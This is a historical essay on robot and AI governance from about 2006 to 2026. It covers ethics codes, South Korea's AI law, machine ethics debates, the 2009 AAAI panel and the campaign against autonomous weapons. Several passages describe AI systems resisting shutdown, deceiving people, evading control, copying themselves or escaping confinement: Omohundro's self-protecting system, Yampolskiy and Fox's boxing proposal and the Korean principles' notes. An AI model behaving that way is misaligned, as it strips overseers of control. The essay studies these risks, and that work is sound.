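None of the codes included a plan for a machine that people could no longer control. The EURON contributors put off most questions about humanlike machines, and the Japanese guidelines were about physical hazards. The Korean project came closest to addressing the problem. Human control was one of its stated aims, and the 2008 Act mentions the "destruction of social order" as a possible result of robots' growing intelligence, but the draft charter dealt with disobedience by requiring robots to obey.

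Boden and colleagues called robots "simply tools" and mentioned off-switches as one way for designers to respect people's rights. An off-switch is a good safeguard for a machine that doesn't resist being switched off, but a weaker one for the self-protecting system Omohundro had described. Their third rule, that robots should be safe, could in principle cover such a system, but they had in mind the tests used for household appliances, toys and software.

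This was a sensible choice for the care robots of 2010. They could fall on their owners or send private video to the wrong person, but they had no prospect of taking control from people.

### Later standards and South Korea's AI law

The British principles have the clearest record of later use. According to Boden and colleagues, they became part of British Standard BS 8611, a 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark also cited them in a 2015 paper on research priorities for AI. Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute the year before, so at least one person in an AI-risk organisation knew of the principles. The citation doesn't show that they changed anyone's plans.

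Influence between the other codes is harder to establish. Veruggio wrote that the Korean and Japanese projects "follow" the European one, which may mean only that they came later.

In South Korea, Hwang and Park counted seven ethics charters for robots or AI between 2007 and 2019, beginning with the draft robot charter of 2007. The Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association's 2019 charter called a kill switch essential, because an AI that learns on its own may not learn what its makers intended. Hwang and Park found that the text of the charters dealt well with lethal AI weapons, yet the country had been developing an armed robot for its northern border since 2006. They suggested that this mismatch might be because the charters were not compulsory.

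South Korea's AI Basic Act is legally binding. It dates from 21 January 2025 and, according to the Vietnamese legal site Pháp luật và Phát triển, took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act gives businesses special responsibilities for "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in medical care, hiring or lending. KLRI (2025) also lists articles on impact assessments, investigations, criminal penalties and fines. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European Union's threshold, may have to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The largest fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

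The South Korean government issued *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026) (AI Ethics Principles of the Republic of Korea) on 21 August 2026, under Article 27 of the AI Basic Act. It sets out three values, including human dignity, and seven principles, including safety and transparency. Its preface cites the Act as its basis, not the robot law, and no source shows that its drafters worked from the 2007 charter. Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026) stressed that the principles make users responsible as well as developers. All the duties fall on people and organisations, and users must not shift their responsibility onto the AI.

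The 2026 text goes further than any of the earlier codes on loss of control. According to its explanatory notes, more autonomous AI might deliberately deceive people, evade human control, or copy and spread itself even if nobody intended it to. Suppliers should provide ways to check, restrict or stop a system where necessary, and government bodies should share information so that they can detect new dangers early. The principles are not legally binding and the notes add no duties, so a company that ignored this advice would face a penalty only if it also broke the Act or another law.

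## Machine ethicists' calls for oversight, 2006–2013

The British principles assigned every duty to people. Machine ethicists, most of them philosophers or computer scientists, wanted to build machines that would themselves take moral considerations into account. Several also asked for institutions to oversee such machines, partly because they expected the machines' moral judgment to be poor for a long time.

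### Building ethics into machines

*Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) traces machine ethics to a research programme that Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson conceived around 2000 to study how to make a computer or robot behave acceptably when its choices affect people.

Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, imagined a driverless train that has to run down either five railway workers or a child. The driverless trains of the day could not take the difference into account. They also described a real case. Colin Allen, a philosopher, had driven from Texas to California when a petrol pump rejected his credit card, because the company's computer had flagged its use almost 2,000 miles from home as suspicious. He telephoned, and a human lifted the block. Allen and his co-authors asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused someone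 they loved a life-saving operation.

They argued that ordinary product safety could not deal with this. Hundreds of engineers at different companies build the parts of a complex system, and often none of them can predict what the whole will do in a new situation. The machine would therefore need to recognise possible harm and choose its actions accordingly. They called such a machine an "artificial moral agent" and put aside whether it would be conscious or truly moral.

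Allen and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, described the main approaches in their book *Moral Machines* (2009). In a top-down approach, programmers turn an ethical theory or a set of rules, such as utilitarianism or the Ten Commandments, into a program. An inspector can read the rules, but rules conflict and somebody has to interpret them. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns acceptable behaviour from experience, as a child does, or acquires it through simulated evolution. The machine may then pick up distinctions that nobody can put into words, but finding out what it has learned is harder.

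Hybrids combine the two. The Andersons worked on a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine. If the patient refuses, the robot has to decide whether to accept the refusal or tell a doctor. The programmers gave the robot a list of duties, such as preventing harm and respecting the patient's choice, and the robot learned to balance them from cases an ethicist had already judged.

Wallach and Allen doubted that top-down design would be enough, but a reviewer of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews disagreed. He pointed to a program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya that reasoned about runaway trolleys using the principle of double effect, which sometimes permits harm as a side effect but not as a means. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy made the opposite complaint in an online discussion of Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), arguing that people have no general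 rules for such judgments. Juries decide case by case whether somebody was negligent, and a small change in the facts can change the answer. Dancy thought a neural network might learn this skill from past cases, and that engineers might then copy it into other machines, which nobody can do with a person's judgment. Allen replied that general rules still had some use as rules of thumb.

Today's chatbots are roughly this kind of hybrid. Developers train them on many examples, often add written principles, as in Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", and can copy the result as often as they like.

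### Oversight of machines already in use

Allen and Wallach did not expect full moral agents soon. Philosophy Now's review of their book, *Moral Machines*, explains a distinction they borrowed from the computer ethicist James Moor. An implicitly ethical machine behaves within moral limits, as a cash machine does when it pays out the right amount. An explicitly ethical machine uses moral procedures to choose what to do, and a full moral agent is something like an adult human. Allen and Wallach concentrated on the explicit kind. In 2011 Allen wrote that machines capable of following moral principles seemed "as remote today as the word 'robot' is old". The word dates from a Czech play of 1920.

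This meant machines would make decisions they could not judge well. In 2006 Allen and colleagues wrote that if artificial moral agents had clear limits, people would have to intervene more in machines' decisions.

*Moral Machines* has a section on public policy called "Embrace, Reject, or Regulate", which Wallach read from in a talk later published as Wallach (2010). The section includes an example from Peter Norvig of Google. If robots drove half the cars in the United States and road deaths fell from about 42,000 a year to 31,000, would the manufacturers get a reward or ten thousand lawsuits? Wallach and Allen thought existing law and insurance could handle such cases, along with any new protection the companies persuaded legislatures to give them.

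In *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen expected demands to restrict or even ban sophisticated AI long before anyone seriously considered giving robots rights. They thought officials would find it hard to tell real social problems from speculation. Wallach thought review boards for robotics research were a long way off, and that people would call for them if researchers started building robots that could feel pain. On oversight, the book mostly forecast the politics, and Wallach did not propose an institution until later.

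Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, wanted faster action. In *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics*, published in *Science*, Sharkey (2008) estimated that manufacturers would have sold about 5.5 million service robots by the end of that year. Companies in Japan and South Korea had developed robots that could talk to children, play games with them and let a parent watch from a computer. Because such a robot could keep a child physically safe, Sharkey feared parents might leave the child with it for many hours a day, or even several days.

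Nobody knew how being cared for by a robot would affect a child, and nobody could ethically run the experiment. Sharkey cited studies in which infant monkeys that could attach only to lifeless substitute mothers developed severe social problems. Those studies involved extreme deprivation, so they are weak evidence about a robot that minds a child for an hour while a parent shops. But he was right that the existing rules did not cover the danger. Japan's 2007 safety guidelines dealt with physical hazards, so a robot could meet all of them and still leave a child lonely. Parents might be liable for neglect, but no court had tested this in a case involving a robot.

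He had similar worries about old people being cared for only by machines. In the same article he warned about autonomous weapons, which he later campaigned against. He called for public and international discussion to set guidelines before the industry and busy parents settled the matter themselves. He did not say who should write the guidelines or enforce them.

Sharkey also contributed to *Autonomous Systems*, which the Royal Academy of Engineering published in August 2009 after a British round table. The participants asked for regulation partly because they wanted the technology to succeed. They thought the lack of a legal framework was holding back driverless cars, because nobody could insure the cars without one, and they urged the government to consider its policy early. They also wanted someone to decide who would certify such systems.

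The Academy was more worried about "smart homes", which track an old person's movements and the contents of the fridge. Companies were already developing these with little ethical research. The participants asked who should control the data and whether someone with failing memory could consent to the monitoring. They concluded that programmers should not be left to settle such questions, whether deliberately or by accident.

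They asked whether every autonomous system needs an off-switch, since a frightened operator might use it at the wrong moment. They also opposed a moratorium on every line of research that worried the public, pointing out that society accepted the early railways for their advantages even though they killed people.

### The AAAI panel at Asilomar

The largest discussion among AI researchers took place in 2008–2009. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. According to AAAI, the panel was to consider the value of research guidelines and of policies that might constrain autonomous systems.

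The panel's 25 members included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Margaret Boden. Boden helped to write the British principles a year later. Wallach and Allen (2009) noted in their blog post *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that nobody from the machine ethics community had attended.

The panel talked by email and telephone for several months, then met at Asilomar at the end of February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that they chose Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", although they also liked the link to the biologists' 1975 meeting there. They stressed that genetic engineering had been advancing fast in 1975, whereas many AI researchers were disappointed by their own field's progress.

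Three subgroups did the work:

- **Pace, concerns and control.** This group reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion and popular fears about AI. Members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. They still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the range of things a complex system might do, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".
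- **Shorter-term challenges.** This group recommended work on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on smooth handovers between machine and human control. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to make computer viruses that learn about their victims and act in secret. The members knew of no such case yet and wanted defensive research to start before there was one.
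- **Ethical and legal issues.** This group discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system did something costly and unforeseen, and what might happen when machines appear to have feelings. It recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and lawyers.

The first group also suggested telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, but Horvitz and Selman did not print that explanation. Disappointing progress is a reason to expect powerful AI later, but it doesn't show that people could control it once it arrived. The interim report also recommended no guidelines or policies of the kind the panel had set out to consider.

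The final report had still not appeared when Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted the interim one in a book about the singularity. In a reply printed with it, the AI researcher Itamar Arel warned that dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vernor Vinge was friendlier, agreeing that better collaboration between people and computers was important. He thought it was the best way to make sure things turned out well.

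Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, recalled that in 2009 the panel saw no great urgency and thought the warnings, which came from outside AI, were too alarmist. Five years later a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, described a new long-term study that grew out of the panel.

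### Safety engineering against machine ethics

The panel thought the public worried too much about superintelligence, but Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thought machine ethicists were not concerned enough. In his 2011 paper *Artificial intelligence safety engineering: Why machine ethics is a wrong approach*, he called it misguided to let machines make ethical decisions. He wanted a science of safety engineering that would produce systems able to prove they were safe.

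Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, expanded the argument in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2014). They complained that most papers in machine ethics only argued over which school of human ethics to program, and that the field dealt with machines of roughly human intelligence or less. Such machines might obey the law, as people do, because they fear punishment and gain from cooperation. A superintelligence could escape punishment and would need nothing from people, so it would have neither reason to obey.

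Their best argument is that a machine could know what people consider right without wanting to do it. It could pass a moral examination just by predicting people's answers. Like Hibbard and Yudkowsky, they expected a superintelligence to find ways around any rules, so it would have to want the right things from the start and keep wanting them while it redesigned itself.

Yampolskiy and Fox made this last condition their "grand challenge", asking for a safety mechanism that still works after thousands of generations of self-improvement. If each redesign has a 99.9% chance of preserving the machine's goals, the chance that they survive 1,000 redesigns is only about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% would require a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 100,000 per redesign. Yampolskiy and Fox therefore wanted mathematical proof, but admitted that nobody knew how to provide it. One obstacle is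 Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits what a formal system can prove about its own soundness.

In the meantime, Yampolskiy and Fox suggested confining the AI and asking it only "safe questions". For example, a scientist might have two possible cures for cancer, exactly one of which works, and each needs three years of testing. Choosing at random wastes a year and a half on average. An AI could say which to test first, and a wrong answer would waste three years at most. Because humans designed both cures, neither can be a trap, and a one-bit answer has little room for a hidden message. Yampolskiy and Fox still regarded confinement as a stopgap that a superintelligence might defeat. They also wanted expert boards to review AGI research before it began.

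Machine ethicists replied, in effect, that existing machines were already causing problems. In an interview with the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), Allen pointed out that machines were approving credit card payments, allocating hospital resources and guarding national borders. Wallach had complained that very few articles discussed how to give machines moral judgment, compared with the number on speculative futures. The strongest argument for this view is that engineers can learn from existing machines. They can test an ethical program in a hospital today, find its mistakes and correct them, but they cannot test a safeguard on a superintelligence that nobody has built. Legislators also have limited time, and may spend it on speculative machines instead of those already in use.

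This reply is vulnerable to Yampolskiy and Fox's main point, that lessons from weak machines may not carry over to strong ones. In 2006 Allen and colleagues said that advanced robots would not enslave or exterminate people, but gave little argument beyond humanity's record of adapting to its technology.

The two camps were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Wallach treated "friendly AI" as another name for machine ethics, and the last chapter of *Moral Machines* discusses the singularity. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm, from the other camp, looked for a machine ethics that would still work in an intelligence explosion. They recommended theories based on what people would prefer under ideal conditions.

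Machines now make or influence decisions about hiring, loans and medical care, as the machine ethicists expected, and much of today's AI law is about those uses. Today's chatbots also support Yampolskiy and Fox's distinction between knowing and wanting, but their remedy is not yet possible, because no developer can prove mathematically that a leading model is safe. Yampolskiy later gave more weight to institutions. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) lists regulation among the few most promising responses for the medium term.

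### A coordinating committee for each technology

Wallach made his own proposal for an institution in 2013, with Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. They presented it at a conference in Phoenix that May, in *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Marchant and Wallach, 2013), and explained it at length two years later in *Coordinating Technology Governance*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology.

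They thought new technologies suffered from too many uncoordinated rule-makers. Nanotechnology had more than a dozen significant voluntary schemes, and several government agencies also worked on it. AI had the opposite problem, since no American agency was responsible for its risks. They therefore proposed a Governance Coordination Committee for each technology, and compared its role to that of an orchestra conductor.

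The committee would track the technology and every rule or proposal about it, then point out gaps. If drones arrived in American skies, for example, it might notice that the aviation regulator did not deal with privacy. It might then bring companies, legislators and campaigners together to find a remedy. It would also distinguish near dangers from speculative ones for journalists and the public, a task that Wallach and Allen had expected officials to find very hard.

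The proposed body would have no power to make rules. It would have to look first for "soft law", such as codes of conduct, industry standards and certification, and recommend legislation only if soft law would not work. Marchant and Wallach thought it could still put pressure on an industry by warning that the alternative was a more bureaucratic law. In the 2013 version of the proposal, it could also offer help with funding and lower liability.

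The warning's effect depends on whether companies believe it. Suppose a voluntary code would cost an industry $10 million a year and a law would cost it $30 million. Accepting the code would save the industry money only if refusing it would raise the chance of a law by more than one in three. Unlike the members of an orchestra, companies have not already agreed to follow a conductor.

Marchant and Wallach called funding probably the most difficult question. They listed four possibilities:

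1. Congress could pay, perhaps for a pilot project.
2. A private foundation could pay.
3. Government and industry could share the cost, as the Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers do for the Health Effects Institute.
4. Companies could pay membership fees. The International Council on Nanotechnology had charged them $50,000 a year, and some campaign groups had been reluctant to join as a result.

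They advised against relying on industry alone. They also asked in public whether the scheme was "hopelessly naive". They answered that governments manage complicated things once they recognise the need, although this often takes a tragedy. They suggested trying the scheme first on AI and robotics, because opinions there had not yet hardened as they had over genetically modified food.

### What became of the committees

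The trial began in 2016 as a project called Building Global Infrastructure to Ensure that AI and Robotics are Beneficial. By the time of *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (2018), Wallach and Marchant had decided that the main committee should be international, either within the United Nations or as a new organisation, with national and regional committees alongside it.

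They also tried to give soft law some force. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company for deceiving customers if it publicly promises to follow a code and then breaks it. Courts can treat an industry standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Insurers can refuse cover to companies without a risk-management programme, much as Karnow's registry would have refused a certificate. Journals and funders can turn away researchers who ignore the rules.

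These measures are useful against companies that need insurance, grants or a good reputation. The first also gives companies a reason to avoid making promises, since they can't then be accused of breaking them. Journals have no power over a developer that keeps its research secret.

No government appears to have set up a committee of the kind Marchant and Wallach described. Wallach continued to work on international rules at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen argued in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* that governments were too slow to agree on binding international rules with an authority to enforce them, and that soft law would have to serve some of the same purposes until they did.

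The United Nations came closest to setting up his international committee. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, which summarises the evidence, and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others can meet. Wallach and Marchant had wanted a committee to do these two jobs, among others, though by 2025 many other people had proposed similar bodies. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can make binding rules.

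## The campaign against autonomous weapons, 2009–2013

Noel Sharkey, who had already warned about armed robots, founded a committee with three other academics in September 2009 to press for limits on military robots. In November 2013 the members of an international weapons treaty agreed to hold a meeting on autonomous weapons. No proposal about AGI or superintelligence came close to getting on a diplomatic agenda in those years.

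### The Sheffield committee and the Berlin statement

Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) asked governments to discuss banning armed autonomous machines, robot weapons in space, and nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. It also proposed limits on the range and weapons of remote-controlled vehicles.

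Nobody had appointed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), despite its official-sounding name. The robotics blog BotJunkie described it as "Well Intentioned But Kinda Ridiculous" in a post that ICRAC later listed on its website.

A year later it held a workshop in Berlin, on 20–22 September 2010. *Arms Control for Robots*, a notice of the event from the German peace research foundation Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung, describes its purpose as a first systematic look at how arms control for armed robots might work. A majority of the participants voted for a joint statement. Others disagreed with its ethics or its political strategy, and some could not vote because of where they worked. Twenty-one people signed individually, including Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose blog published an excerpt within days as *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010).

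The Berlin statement's main principle is that machines must not decide on the use of force, whether to kill or injure a person, begin a battle or begin a war. At least one human must be personally responsible for each such decision. The signatories allowed exceptions where automation had long been customary, or where it was needed to protect people from an immediate threat. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles would probably qualify. They refused an exception for robots that need to fire quickly to save themselves, and welcomed the prospect that their rule would make armed robots less effective. They hoped the rule would help prevent "the nightmare, so often foretold, of the loss of human control" over war.

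The statement also proposed limits on remotely controlled vehicles, including their number, range, payload and endurance. These limits address a weakness in any ban on autonomy. A drone that waits for a human order and one that doesn't may differ only in their software, which an inspector cannot see from outside and an owner can quickly change. The proposed limits are easier to verify because an inspector can count drones and measure their fuel tanks.

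### Distinction and proportionality

The campaigners' legal argument rests on two rules that bind every army. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Distinction is hard for a machine because the law protects people according to what they are doing. A farmer carrying a rifle to guard his goats is a civilian. A man in the same clothes who is burying a bomb is a lawful target, but he stops being one if he is too badly wounded to fight or tries to surrender. A camera can detect the rifle, but the two men differ mostly in their intentions.

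Proportionality has no agreed unit of measurement. Armies already use software to estimate how many people a bomb will kill in a given building. Somebody then has to decide whether destroying a radio transmitter is worth three civilian lives. The answer depends on whether the enemy has a second transmitter or is about to retreat. A programmer could write in a fixed ratio of civilian deaths to military value, but no lawyer or general has ever supplied one.

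Both arguments concern what machines could do at the time. Image recognition has improved enormously since 2009, so the objection that a robot can't tell a rifle from a broom is much weaker now. Comparing lives with military advantage is as hard for machines as it was then, although human commanders don't have a good method for this either.

### Arkin's case for robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He and the campaigners knew each other's work. Canning and Dabringer's *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems* included contributions from Arkin as well as from Altmann, Asaro and Sparrow.

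Arkin's argument began with how soldiers behave. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, and only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. He argued that many war crimes come from fear, anger or a desire for revenge, which robots do not have. A robot also does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure, whereas a frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to stop.

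In his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Arkin designed a program called an "ethical governor", which stands between the robot's decision to fire and its weapon:

1. The robot's planning software proposes an attack.
2. The governor compares the proposal with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's orders. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. The governor checks that the orders positively call for an attack on this kind of target. If they don't, the robot does not fire.
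4. The governor estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and aiming point, and picks the least harmful. It blocks the attack if even that would do too much harm for a target of this importance.

A second program, modelled on guilt, takes weapons away from the robot if it does more damage than predicted. One of Arkin's test scenarios was based on a 2006 event in which an American drone filmed about 190 people, whom the US military took to be Taliban fighters, at a funeral in Afghanistan. The military did not attack because its rules forbade strikes on cemeteries. In Arkin's simulation, the governor also blocks the attack.

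The funeral case shows both the appeal and the limits of the design. The governor works there because someone has entered that the place is a cemetery and that the people are fighters. Sharkey objected that no robot could establish such facts reliably. The last step also requires a number for how much harm each target justifies, so it does not solve the problem of proportionality.

Human Rights Watch replied differently, arguing that emotions also restrain killing. A robot cannot feel compassion for its victims, and soldiers sometimes refuse an autocrat's order to fire on their own people, whereas robots would obey it. Human Rights Watch (2013) counted the loss of this restraint among the dangers of autonomous weapons.

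One could also give Arkin's governor only a veto. A soldier would choose the target and pull the trigger, and the program would block any shot that broke a rule. This would prevent some of the crimes in the Army's survey without letting a machine start an attack. It would not help when communications fail or events move too fast for a person, which is when armies most want autonomy.

Arkin, who never claimed that autonomous weapons were ready, supported a moratorium in 2013 until they could meet the legal standard. He opposed only a permanent ban. If he is right that robots could one day kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, a permanent ban would mean more civilian deaths, and its supporters need an argument that does not depend on how well the weapons perform.

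### Responsibility, dignity and easier wars

Sparrow had supplied one such argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who are clearly trying to surrender, for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be expensive. Someone should answer for this war crime, but Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft might act in unexpected ways. The commander who sent it did not order the attack and could not have predicted it. The machine made the decision, but no punishment would matter to it. Sparrow concluded that it is unjust to fight with such weapons. He compared them to child soldiers, who have enough independence to escape their commander's control but not enough to bear full responsibility.

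An army could hold the commander responsible for what the weapon does. Sparrow thought this would be unfair because the commander lacks control over the result. But a commander who sends out a weapon knowing that its behaviour is unpredictable has made a choice, much like one who lays mines near a village, and it seems fair to blame him for that. Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest for machines that nobody can predict, and weaker for a thoroughly tested weapon with a narrow task.

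Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of human dignity. JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) quotes him as saying, "Machines lack morality and mortality". He meant that whoever takes a life should be able to understand what that involves. When an algorithm selects the person to be killed, no human has considered whether that person should die.

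One difficulty with this argument is that soldiers using existing weapons seldom consider their victims individually either. An artillery crew that shells a wood does not consider each person in it. But somebody decided to shell that wood at that moment, and Heyns wanted a human to make at least that decision. Unlike the argument from distinction, this one still applies if the machines become very accurate, but people who do not share the intuition behind it have little reason to accept it.

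Arkin's comparison of robots with soldiers holds the number of battles fixed, but critics doubted that it would stay fixed. A government that can send robots does not have to justify soldiers' deaths to its voters, so it may go to war over smaller matters. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill a civilian in 2% of firefights and Arkin's robots do so in 1%. Soldiers would kill 20 civilians in 1,000 firefights, so robots would save civilian lives only if they fought in fewer than 2,000.

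The argument that autonomous weapons spare the attacker's troops also applies to cruise missiles and remotely controlled drones, so it gives no reason to ban autonomous weapons in particular. The Berlin signatories accepted this and asked for limits on remotely controlled weapons too.

### "Losing Humanity" and the Pentagon's directive

On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report that brought most of these arguments together and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* concluded that such weapons would be unlikely to satisfy the laws of war on the most common modern battlefields. The academics now had an ally with researchers, lawyers and long experience of lobbying governments.

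Two days later the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) calls the first policy on such weapons from any country. US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defines what American forces may build and who has to approve it:

| Type of weapon | What it may attack | Approval |
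|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous: attacks only targets that an operator has selected | People or objects | The ordinary process for new weapons |
| Autonomous but under human supervision, for defending a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or overwhelming attack | Objects such as missiles, but not people | The ordinary process |
| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-physical force such as electronic jamming | Equipment | The ordinary process |
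| Any other autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon | Anything lawful, including people | Three senior officials, before development and again before use |

The three officials were the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had to confirm that the weapon would finish an attack in the time its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. They also had to check its protection against tampering, its test results and its legality. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence could waive everything except the legal review. A drone that lost its radio link was not to pick new targets unless it had received the special approval. The directive did not apply to mines or cyber weapons.

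Campaigners often described the directive as stricter than it was. At the launch of their campaign, Human Rights Watch said it required a human "in-the-loop", meaning that a person takes each decision to use lethal force, and called it in effect the world's first moratorium. The directive contains no such requirement. All the weapons it covers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It would permit a robot that hunts people on its own once three officials had approved it twice. This makes it a licensing system rather than a moratorium, with the same department applying for and granting the licence.

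Mark Gubrud, a physicist and ICRAC member, read the directive correctly within a week in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). He summed up the policy as "Let the machines target other machines; Let men target men". He noticed that the directive included guidelines for reviewing weapons outside the approved types, which suggested that approval would not be extraordinary. He also thought it was well designed to deflect the legal criticism, because it made commanders and operators responsible for obeying the laws of war. He expected the pressure for faster weapons to come mainly from machines fighting machines, which the policy largely allowed.

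The Pentagon's policy and ICRAC's Berlin statement overlap more than either side acknowledged. Both accept automatic defence against incoming missiles and treat machines that select human targets as the more serious issue. ICRAC wanted to prohibit those machines, whereas the Pentagon wanted to decide on them case by case.

The directive was due to expire in November 2022 unless renewed. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it the following January. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new version revised the policy but did not radically change it.

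### From London to Geneva in seven months

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London on 23 April 2013, with Human Rights Watch as its coordinator. It called for a treaty and national laws to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone used them. Several of its member organisations had helped win the bans on antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. The campaign was already building contacts in ten countries, including Egypt, Japan and Pakistan.

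The campaign's demand was narrower than ICRAC's. It did not ask for limits on the number or range of remotely controlled drones, which the United States was then using heavily. A government could therefore discuss killer robots without defending or giving up weapons it already relied on. But the demand also left out the limits that an inspector could most easily check.

*Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) was already in print. Heyns's predecessor, Philip Alston, had asked in 2010 for a UN study of robotic weapons. The report defined "lethal autonomous robotics" in nearly the same words as the Pentagon, as weapons that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". Heyns wanted each state to declare a moratorium on producing, acquiring and using such weapons until there was an agreed framework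 for their future, according to CRIN's *UN expert calls for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots*. He did not ask for an immediate treaty ban. A state can declare a moratorium alone and end it later, so a moratorium is much easier to agree to than a permanent ban.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots circulated a summary of the UN report on 21 May. Its *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) describes the campaign's work at the UN in Geneva a week later. On 30 May Heyns addressed the Human Rights Council, warned of "mechanical slaughter" and asked for a "collective pause". According to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, this was the first time states had discussed the subject in an international forum. Pakistan called for a ban, while Britain opposed even a moratorium, arguing that existing law was enough.

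Politicians elsewhere soon took up the subject. ICLA's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* lists a House of Commons meeting less than a month later and a European Parliament resolution.

The Human Rights Council cannot write weapons treaties, so the campaigners needed another forum. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In November 2013 its 117 parties agreed to hold a meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" the following May, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records. The meeting was to last four days and had no power to negotiate.

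### Why diplomats took up this proposal

The campaign against autonomous weapons had advantages that proposals for regulating AGI lacked. Killer robots and their victims were easy to picture, and early versions existed, such as South Korea's armed border robot. Years of argument about American drone strikes had already made journalists and officials attentive. People could see the problem without accepting a forecast about superintelligence. The campaign also sought to restrict states' own conduct in war, which treaties have done since the nineteenth century, whereas Hibbard and others wanted to regulate what private researchers might one day build.

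Campaigners could work through the existing treaty, whose members met in Geneva every year and could add a protocol without creating a new organisation. There was also a precedent for banning a future weapon, because in 1995 the members had banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had deployed them in battle. By contrast, it was unclear in 2013 which government ministry would be responsible for AGI.

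The disarmament groups knew how to use such a forum. The campaign against landmines had started in 1992 with a handful of organisations and led to a treaty in 1997. Its members had learned to define a weapon narrowly, recruit a few friendly governments and supply their diplomats with drafts. Sharkey and his colleagues provided technical authority, and the groups provided staff in Geneva. AI-risk organisations of the time lacked the groups' experience, had little contact with people who had it, and took little part in the campaign against autonomous weapons.

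It is difficult to say which of these advantages mattered most, since the campaign had them all at once. The decision of November 2013 was also easy for states to accept, because it only committed them to holding a four-day meeting. A state that intended to build autonomous weapons could attend without changing its plans. A proposal for a four-day meeting on AGI might have found more support than any of the agencies and bans that people actually proposed.

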